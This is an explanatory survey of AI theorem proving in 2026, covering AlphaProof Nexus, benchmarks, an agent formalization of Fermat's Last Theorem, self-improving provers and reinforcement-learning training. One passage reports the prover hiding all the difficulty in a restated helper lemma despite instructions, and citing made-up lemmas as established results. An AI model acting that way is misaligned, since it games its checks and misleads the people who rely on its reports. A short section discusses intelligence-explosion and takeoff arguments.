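In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. They also tested it on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which Gemini had translated into Lean. For each OEIS sequence, the agent first had to prove that the Lean definition produced the right opening terms.

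AlphaProof Nexus has four versions. In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work without communicating. Each copy edits a Lean file in which `sorry` stands in for the proof, and uses Lean's error messages to guide its next edit. If a `sorry` remains at the end of a session, the copy adds a comment on what it has learned and starts a new session from the edited file.

A second version can send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A third lets the copies share a pool of partial proofs and build on the promising ones. Lean can't score partial proofs, so a cheaper model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The comparisons produce Elo ratings, like those used in chess. The full agent has both AlphaProof and the shared pool.

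The full agent solved 9 of the 353 Erdős statements, at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each, and 44 of the 492 OEIS conjectures. One of the nine was Problem 125, open since 1996. Let A be the set of sums of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, …) and B the set of sums of distinct powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, …). The question was whether the numbers formed by adding a member of A to a member of B have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

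In one run, AlphaProof proved the easier lemmas but failed on the main one. The agent then split the main lemma into smaller claims. One was that powers of 3 and powers of 4 come close to each other at arbitrarily large sizes, and another was that each near match leaves a gap in the sums. For example, 3⁴ = 81 and 4³ = 64. The members of A below 81 are at most 40, and the members of B below 64 are at most 21, so no sum equals 62 or 63. When the two powers are very close, the gap covers about a sixth of the numbers below them. AlphaProof proved all the smaller claims, and the finished proof uses such near matches repeatedly to show that the sums have lower density zero.

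The nine statements come from seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) judge in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the agent clearly resolved four of the problems. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both remain open. Whether it resolved Problem 741 depends partly on what Erdős meant by "density".

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best partial proofs for a sample of unsolved problems. The agent had often moved all the difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the theorem slightly differently, and instructions not to do this had no effect. Other partial proofs relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results but had made up. A busy reader of a prose proof might accept such a citation, but Lean requires a proof of the lemma.

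The basic agent, a strong language model with feedback from Lean, later solved all nine Erdős statements too. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on Problems 125 and 138, but it cost about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of them. The comparison covers only statements the full agent had already solved, so the basic agent might have solved fewer of the 353, or different ones.

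### The same conjectures with a simpler agent

In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the same 492 conjectures to general models in a much simpler harness. Each model had a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget. With at most $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147, or 30%, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. Part of the improvement may come from newer models, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 appeared two to three months after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus.

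Adamczewski also tried a more elaborate harness with subagents and a persistent memory, and another with an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Neither raised the scores, but a larger budget did. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of a random subset of 100. Success rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending.

Each conjecture Opus 4.8 solved cost an average of $10, not counting failed attempts. If each of the 345 failed attempts used the full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution.

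These are mostly obscure conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues had asked Gemini to choose problems that were interesting but not famous and that suited automated proving. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and the OEIS entries for 47% list no links or references. Adamczewski did not recheck the Lean statements, and translation errors may have made some of the solved statements easier than the original conjectures.

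### Problems chosen for their difficulty

Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, had criticized using its problem list to measure AI progress. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and many of those that AI had solved were obscure and had solutions close to known techniques. Some of the listed problems weren't open. Sawhney and Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

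For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom therefore selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and looked especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

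| Study | Open statements | Limit per statement | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős | 353 | 3,000 sessions | 9 (2.5%) |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, OEIS | 492 | not reported | 44 (9%) |
| Adamczewski, all conjectures | 492 | $50 | 147 (30%) |
| Adamczewski, random subset | 100 | $200 | 44 (44%) |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 | $300 | 2 (3%) |

At this success rate, a solution to one of Bloom's chosen problems costs about $10,000, roughly 80 times the estimate for an OEIS conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra under larger budgets and varying settings, which brought the total to five solved conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000. The model solved Problem 74 in all six attempts and Problem 126 in all four, but solved two others only once in three attempts. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures without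 solving any.

One of the five was Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The cheaper of its two proofs cost $405, which is too much for the result to count toward the benchmark score.

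Gaps in Mathlib can lower scores here, as on FATE-X, because proving a missing standard theorem can take more work than the new part of the proof. Most of AlphaProof Nexus's successes were in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib is well developed.

### Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

In a large formalization, mathematicians already have a proof, and the work is to write out every step and all the earlier mathematics it relies on. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project in 2024 to formalize a proof of the theorem in Lean, and expected it to take years.

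Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents completed a formal proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof contains about 29,500 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents produced about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could make about 30 attempts at a competition problem with 200,000 tokens.

The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument. A solution to Fermat's equation would give an elliptic curve with very unusual properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that a modular form of a particularly simple type would have to exist, but none does. The agents proved several of the deep theorems in this argument only for the special cases the argument needs.

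Early attempts failed. The agents made some progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate, come from these attempts. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform for collaborative formalization from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University.

Prove2Me divides a project into cards. Each card holds one theorem statement, and a graph records which other cards its proof uses. An agent can prove a card by assuming statements that nobody has proved yet, so many agents can work at once. Agents can also use the graph to choose what to prove next when they no longer remember earlier work. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which speeds up compilation. It also stores a plain-language description of each statement so that agents can find results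 to reuse. LEAP used a graph of shared lemmas for a similar purpose, but on single competition problems.

Agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, because a false statement can waste a lot of effort if other proofs depend on it. On the last day, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

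The agents also tended to overestimate how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening. They estimated that a later step would take weeks, but an agent completed it in just over two hours, mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the difficult part.

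Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, so it could accept a group of cards that assume one another. After the last card was complete, the team planned to recompile the whole proof and check that its graph contained no cycles. Two independent checkers also accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the theorem, although they occasionally suggested priorities. But the agents had detailed human accounts to follow, and they adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. Most of the code is not in a form that Mathlib would accept, but Buzzard considers it solid enough to build on because later parts of the proof already rest on thousands of earlier results.

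Smaller projects now need far fewer resources. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalize Vinogradov's three-primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### New theorems in prose and in Lean

Models that search formally, such as AlphaProof Nexus, have Lean check their attempts while they look for a proof. Many of the best-known AI results of 2026 instead began as prose or an explicit example, and formalization came later. The table below draws on Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

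| Result | Released as | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false (May) | a prose proof | nine mathematicians |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions (July) | an explicit counterexample | Isabelle, within a day |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science (August) | proofs with Lean code | Lean, for all ten |
| The six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure (August) | a 108-page manuscript | Lean, later |
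| Fluid equations with an added force can break down (September) | a proof with about 230,000 lines of Lean | Lean |
| Solutions or progress on 372 problems (October) | 722 manuscripts | about half at release |
| The Riemann hypothesis (November) | about 17 million lines of Lean | Lean |

The unit distance conjecture was that n points in the plane cannot have many more than n pairs exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved it with a construction from algebraic number theory. Bloom calls the solution a watershed because the problem was famous and many mathematicians had worked on it.

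The Jacobian conjecture states that a polynomial map can be reversed if a certain determinant of the map is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude Fable 5, found a three-dimensional map that satisfies this condition but sends different points to the same place. Finding the map was hard, but checking it only requires calculating the determinant and comparing where the map sends those points, so others could quickly verify it in Isabelle.

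OpenAI's October release reported solutions or progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* article summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The release includes a proof that Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment in every direction, have full dimension in four-dimensional space. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. Liu also reports that OSVerify, a proof-checking agent that Liu helped develop, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints.

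Systems that write proofs in prose and systems that search for formal proofs have each solved some Erdős problems. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's prose-writing agent Aletheia solved four open problems in a study of 700 problems. AlphaProof Nexus clearly resolved four from a smaller set of formal statements. The two systems used different models and problems, so these counts don't show which method is better. Aletheia's results do show that an agent can solve open problems without using Lean, though people then have to check its arguments.

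Mathematicians also use agents that write proofs in prose, then formalize only the most important parts. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an agent that worked on Erdős Problem 539. In this problem, one takes a set of n positive whole numbers and, for every pair a and b in the set, divides a by the greatest common divisor of a and b. The goal is to find how few different results are possible. The agent lowered the published upper bound from about n^(2/3) to about n^(1/2), apart from a slower-growing factor, and the exponent 1/2 is correct. For a million numbers, the main term falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Human experts verified the proof, and GPT-5.5 formalized its main ingredients.

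The two methods are starting to merge. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes parts of a proof while still looking for the rest, and uses them to test its ideas much as it would a numerical simulation. Some mathematicians also wait for Lean to verify their work before releasing it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results on fluid equations in September 2026 but held back a fourth because its Lean verification had not finished.

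A Lean proof doesn't necessarily verify the prose proof that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI released both for its result that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity when a suitable force acts on the fluid. Hansen (2026) argues in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the prose proof. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That result limits the translation of arbitrary texts, and experts can still inspect a particular formal theorem. But a reader who wants to rely on the prose proof has to check it separately.

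### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). This tightly limits how irregularly the primes can be distributed. For example, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ primes below 10³⁰, and the hypothesis implies that the standard formula for estimating their number is off by less than 3 × 10¹⁵, or about one part in five trillion.

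On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The main theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Four more theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

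In an earlier attempt to prove the hypothesis, Claude produced only a partial result about the zeros, which Anthropic released as a paper with a Lean formalization. The full proof took Claude and an expert months of repeated work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results each came from a single prompt. Alpöge says he set the direction and Claude proposed the key series of steps, called theta lifts, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

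The result is hard to classify as either formal search or prose first. The written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge released only the Lean code and a short note. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why, and extracting the main ideas will probably take years.

### Famous problems that remain open

Three of the Millennium Prize problems, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, were still open in late November 2026. The Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations concerns fluids without an outside force, so OpenAI's September result did not settle it. On the day of the Riemann proof, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof that fluids can also break down without such a force. The proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but they had not released its numerical part when Liu wrote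 about it later that month.

The Jacobian conjecture is also still open in two dimensions, the case experts care about most. GPT-6 Astra failed on many well-known problems in FrontierMath Erdős. One is the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7.

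## What would a self-improving prover be, and why do people expect one?

So far, provers have improved mostly because people trained larger models, wrote better harnesses and paid for more computing. A self-improving prover would need less of this help because its own output would improve its later versions, with little or no new human input.

People use "self-improvement" to mean at least five different things. Suppose a prover has just proved that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a, using the fact that squares are never negative.

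| What the system does | Example | What it still needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on its own checked proofs | It becomes more likely to try squares on the next inequality. | Problems to attempt |
| Sets its own problems | It asks whether 12a ≤ 36a² + 1, and proves it. | A way to tell which problems are worth setting |
| Adds its own definitions and lemmas | It proves that ba ≤ ca² + 1 for every a whenever b² ≤ 4c, which covers both inequalities. | A rule for which lemmas to keep |
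| Changes its own search or training code | It rewrites its search to try such lemmas early on. | A test of whether the new code is better |
| Becomes better at AI research in general | It invents a training method that also helps models that don't prove theorems. | Computing power for experiments |

A system can do one of these without the others. The guided version of E trained on its own proofs of Mizar problems, but people supplied every problem. The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem built up thousands of reusable lemmas, which doesn't require retraining.

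### When does a loop keep going?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a prover's ability is scored in points, with no maximum. The first round of self-improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is 10 × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r), or 10n if r = 1.

| r | Gain after 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
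| 0.5 | 19 | just under 20 | just under 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 65 | 88 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 200 | none |
| 1.1 | 61 | 159 | 573 | none |

With r = 0.5, every round makes the prover better, but the total never exceeds 20 points. With r = 1.1, the total grows without limit. The two kinds of loop can be hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, the loop with r = 0.9 is only 20 points behind the loop with r = 1.1, though only the first has a ceiling.

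In one real loop, the Mizar experiment, r was roughly 0.25 and then 0.46, judging by how many solutions each round added. If it had stayed at 0.46, all later rounds together would have added only about 240 more solutions. Switching to larger models added over 1,600, so most of the later gain depended on larger models, which the loop did not produce.

A prover that trains repeatedly on a fixed set of problems eventually runs out of ones it can learn from. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study what happens when a conjecturer keeps supplying new problems. They treat all theorems as points in a graph and connect two theorems only if every prover of a given type would succeed on both at nearly the same rate. In each round, the conjecturer moves from the current theorems to random neighbors, and the prover trains on those. Chen and Li prove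 that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if every finite set of theorems has enough connections leading out of it.

Suppose each theorem has three neighbors and the graph branches like a tree. A connected group of n theorems then has n + 2 connections leading out, so a prover that knows more theorems can reach more new ones. If the theorems formed a single line instead, any connected group would have only two such connections, and the prover would gain about the same small number of theorems each round. Even in the tree, the guarantee holds only if the prover learns to prove at least about 94% of what it trains on in each round.

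The theorem assumes the good connections, and real mathematics may not have them everywhere. Exponential growth per round could also be slow in practice if each round takes much longer than the last. Chen and Li point out that a prover can keep learning theorems that are all alike, such as increasingly complicated sums.

### The argument for expecting one

The argument for a self-improving prover has three premises:

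1. A computer can check a formal proof cheaply and exactly.
2. Mathematics has an unlimited supply of problems.
3. Proving theorems resembles programming and other careful reasoning.

If all three hold, a prover can produce as much correct training data as its available compute allows. What it learns should also help with other work, including the design of better provers.

The evidence is strongest for quick, exact checking. In most fields, people have to judge whether a model's answer is good, which limits how many answers can be checked. In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone, a board member of the organization that develops Lean, describes a diagram by the DeepMind researcher David Pfau that explains why mathematics might be special. Game programs can learn from self-play because the rules determine who won. Language models learn from huge collections of human writing but usually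 have no reliable check on their reasoning. Mathematics has both a reliable check and a large body of human writing. However, a kernel checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the theorem is deep or pointless.

To keep improving, a prover needs a steady supply of problems that are just beyond its current ability and that teach it something it can use elsewhere. An unlimited supply of problems does not guarantee this. For example, the statements 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on never run out, but a prover learns nothing from the millionth.

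A constructive proof that something exists contains a procedure for finding it, so a constructive proof that every list has a sorted version contains a sorting program. But to get a program this way, someone must first state exactly what it should do. This is easy for sorting but harder for "a better theorem prover", because the obvious test is to run the new prover on many problems, which is an experiment rather than a proof. Marblestone considers it an open question how far skill at formal mathematics carries over to other reasoning.

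### From Good to the automatic mathematician

The general idea is much older than learned provers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (the passage is reproduced in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). But each machine can be better than the last without an explosion, as happens when r = 0.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, later framed the question as how fast intelligence grows when a system reinvests it in improving itself.

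In 2013, participants in an online debate connected this idea to theorem proving. One, who had a background in pure mathematics, argued that programs could prove only routine theorems and proposed finding proofs of the Sylow theorems as a test. These theorems describe which subgroups a finite group must have. They are simple to state, and their proofs are fairly short but ingenious. Under this test, a program that could find the proofs would be strong evidence of progress toward general AI.

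Others doubted that the weakness of provers was good evidence of how far off general AI was. One expected mathematical ingenuity to be among the last abilities machines would acquire. Another replied that people had once thought the same about chess. Evolution shaped human brains for seeing and moving, not for higher mathematics, so mathematics might be easier for a machine than vision. By the time AI matched people at everyday tasks, it could already be far better than them at mathematics and engineering. Some participants saw this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, in which AI quickly goes from human level to far beyond it. They reasoned that a superhuman chess program is of little use to AI researchers, but a superhuman prover would probably also be a superhuman programmer, and people could ask it to write better provers.

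AI has since proved theorems far harder than Sylow's, and this came with broad progress in AI, as the proposed test assumed. But the takeoff argument starts with a strong prover that becomes useful for building AI. So far, mostly the reverse has happened, with general language models becoming strong provers.

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, set out the most detailed early plan in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019), a draft of a paper published in 2020. He predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade, and thought the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He wanted a system capable of "open-ended self-improvement" that would learn to prove theorems while also learning to translate mathematical papers into formal language. A better prover could fill larger gaps in informal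 arguments, and better translations would give the prover more to learn from.

Szegedy expected direct translation from informal to formal mathematics to be too error-prone. In his design, one model would read an informal statement and predict a list of numbers that roughly captures its meaning. Another would start from proved theorems and make valid inferences until it reached a theorem with similar numbers. The system would train on the nontrivial matches. Every candidate would already be a theorem, so a poor translation could produce an irrelevant statement but not a false one.

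He listed four ways in which such a loop could fail:

- The first translator is too weak to get the loop started.
- The filter accepts bad translations, and training on them makes later translations worse.
- The translator produces so many false statements that progress stalls.
- The system does well in one area of mathematics but never manages to enter another.

In the simple model, the second failure is the most deceptive, because the number of accepted translations could keep growing while their quality fell.

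Szegedy and his colleague Markus Rabe later described their goal as an "automatic mathematician". Some readers questioned the forecast. The essay *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* discusses whether there is a single human level for a machine to reach. The field took a different route from the one Szegedy recommended. To train AlphaProof, Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million informal problems directly into Lean, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

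Several companies now name self-improvement as a goal. Harmonic, which makes the prover Aristotle, says it combines automated theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement" to build mathematical superintelligence. Carina Hong, the founder of its rival Axiom, called recursive self-improvement "a near sight" in a funding statement published in Pulse 2.0's *Axiom*. In March 2026, Axiom announced that it had raised $200 million at a $1.6 billion valuation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

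These companies seem to mean something narrower than Good did. Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math* describes a system that improves through reinforcement learning and self-play, with Lean checking its proofs. It adds that the improvement could continue indefinitely because mathematical knowledge has no upper bound. That doesn't follow, because a prover can reach its own limit even if there is always more mathematics to learn.

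### Is mathematics enough like Go?

Much of the optimism comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed human players at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without using any human games. Like a Go program, a prover follows exact rules, and its result can be checked automatically. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) recounts that some participants at a 2017 meeting on AI and theorem proving therefore hoped deep learning would do for provers what it had done for Go. But the comparison has several weak points.

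The most important difference between a prover and a Go program is that a prover has no opponent. When a Go program plays a copy of itself, the two are equally strong, so the challenge increases as the program improves. A prover instead faces a set of statements. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* that if a statement is far too hard, the rules of logic don't supply an easier one to practice on. In their view, the key benefit of self-play is that it supplies a curriculum without human help. They suggest that continuous self-improvement might therefore come down to generating formal statements of suitably varied difficulty.

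One response is to train a second agent to choose the problems. *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) describes an AlphaZero-style prover with a teacher that learns to generate relevant tasks of the right difficulty. Marblestone describes a similar division in AlphaProof between a "setter" and a "solver". But a problem's difficulty is easier to measure than its value. Szegedy argued in *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI* (2020) that self-play could not work for mathematics until someone solved the problem of "interestingness", or how to decide what to explore.

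Provers also differ from Go programs in having an unlimited choice of tactics. A Go player chooses from at most 361 points, so even a program that starts with random moves will play legal games and learn from them, whereas random text almost never proves anything. Language models can propose plausible tactics, but they learn to do so from human writing, so unlike AlphaZero, a prover built on one does not start from nothing.

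Rewards are also rarer in theorem proving than in Go. Nearly every game of Go has a winner, so each game provides some information about which moves were good, whereas a failed proof attempt usually receives no reward. If a prover succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem, 100 attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one proof. If it succeeds on 0.01%, the chance is about 1%. Szegedy proposed learning from searches that fail to prove their intended theorem. If a prover reasons forward from known facts and proves a different theorem, it can treat that theorem as the goal and train on the path to it. This turns almost every search into a training example, although many of the theorems may be uninteresting.

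Finally, mathematics is much broader than Go. Szegedy notes that a Go player must be able to answer any other player's moves, which keeps the necessary skills within one narrow domain. Mathematics has many loosely connected fields, each with its own methods, and human experts usually master only a few. The specialized networks that guide Vampire had a similar problem on a smaller scale.

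## How far does a prover get by training on its own proofs?

The simplest way for a prover to improve itself is to attempt many problems, keep the proofs that check and train on them. This method is called expert iteration. It starts with a set of formal statements, which need no proofs, and a model that can already prove some of them. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts every statement, usually many times and often with the help of a search.
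2. Lean, or another proof assistant, checks the attempts.
3. The model trains on the correct proofs, usually mixed with human ones.
4. The new model replaces the old one.

The "expert" is the model combined with many attempts or a search. Suppose a model proves a theorem once in every 200 attempts. With 500 attempts, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one proof. After training on that proof, it might succeed once in every five attempts. It may also get better at similar but harder theorems, enough to prove them within 500 attempts in the next round.

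The prove-and-learn loop on the Mizar library worked this way with a classical prover. In 2022, Polu and colleagues applied the method to a language model in Lean and found that alternating between search and training solved far more problems than using the same computation for search alone. When the statements varied enough in difficulty, the model learned to prove increasingly hard ones without seeing a human proof of any of them. A set with only very easy and very hard statements would not have this effect, because the search would find no proofs of the hard ones.

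Expert iteration is still in use. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan. The company used a form of expert iteration to collect formal statements, proof sketches and whole proofs, and then trained the model further with reinforcement learning. The model solved 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F, with up to 72 attempts at each.

### Learning from failed attempts

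Expert iteration throws failed attempts away. Reinforcement learning uses them too, by making successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The usual algorithm for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each theorem, the model makes a group of attempts. Attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

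Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with a limit on how much each update can change. For a group of eight attempts, the advantages are:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

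A success has the largest advantage when it is rare. But if the attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

If a model proves a theorem in 0.01% of its attempts, a group of 32 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of including a success, so nearly all the computation spent on that theorem is wasted. A prover therefore learns mainly from problems it sometimes solves.

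### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way on a very large scale. DeepMind announced the system in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*).

AlphaProof's training problems included about 80 million Lean statements that a version of Gemini translated from the 1 million informal problems, or roughly 80 versions of each. On a sample of IMO problems, Gemini translated 60% correctly on the first attempt. A wrong translation can still be useful for training because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement, and Lean can check either result whether or not the statement matches the original problem.

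**Network and search.** AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to propose tactics and estimate how much of the proof remains. Like HyperTree Proof Search, it uses Monte Carlo tree search and treats the goals that a tactic opens as separate problems. But it scores a proof by its longest branch. If an induction leaves a base case that needs one more tactic and an induction step that needs six, the score depends only on the induction step. The search therefore works first on the goal that looks hardest, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* explains.

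A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof attempts. According to Kripner and Straka, who rebuilt it for NanoProof, after a set number of attempts at a statement, the matchmaker selects it less often if the prover has never proved it or has proved it several times in a row. Most of the effort then goes to statements that the prover solves only some of the time.

**Training on one problem.** If search fails on a hard problem, AlphaProof can train on variants of it. AlphaProof gets no training signal from a problem it never solves, but it can solve some of the variants and learn from those. Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. AlphaProof generates hundreds of thousands of variants and runs its reinforcement learning loop on them.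 This method, called test-time reinforcement learning, raised the share of problems solved by about 15 percentage points over extensive search alone. Kimina-Prover, another Lean prover, later used the technique, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

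AlphaProof had help and time that contestants don't get. People translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have nine hours in total. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all pairs of numbers with some property. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python programs, generated hundreds of candidate answers. The correct one was always among them, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025).

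Kripner and Straka list the computing time that DeepMind reported, in days on one of Google's TPU chips:

| Stage | TPU-days |
|---|---|
| Initial training of the network | 10 |
| Translating the training problems | 100,000 |
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 |
| Training on variants | 500 per problem |

Producing the problems took more computation than learning to solve them. Training on variants of all 244 test problems in miniF2F would take 122,000 TPU-days, about one and a half times as much as the main reinforcement learning.

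### Does the training add new abilities?

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, without adding new abilities. They call this sharpening. To test the claim, they compare the trained model with the original, or base, model when both get many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

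pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a prover has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 47%. At 0.1% per attempt, that chance is only 6%. Training can cause a drop like this on one problem while improving results on others. For example, a model may learn to start nearly every proof with a tactic that usually works, and then rarely try the induction that one unusual theorem needs.

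Suppose a test has two problems, and training raises a prover's success rate on problem A from 20% to 60% but lowers it on problem B from 1% to 0.1%.

| | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.5% | 45% | 74% |
| After training | 30% | 50% | 53% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good with one attempt but clearly worse with 64.

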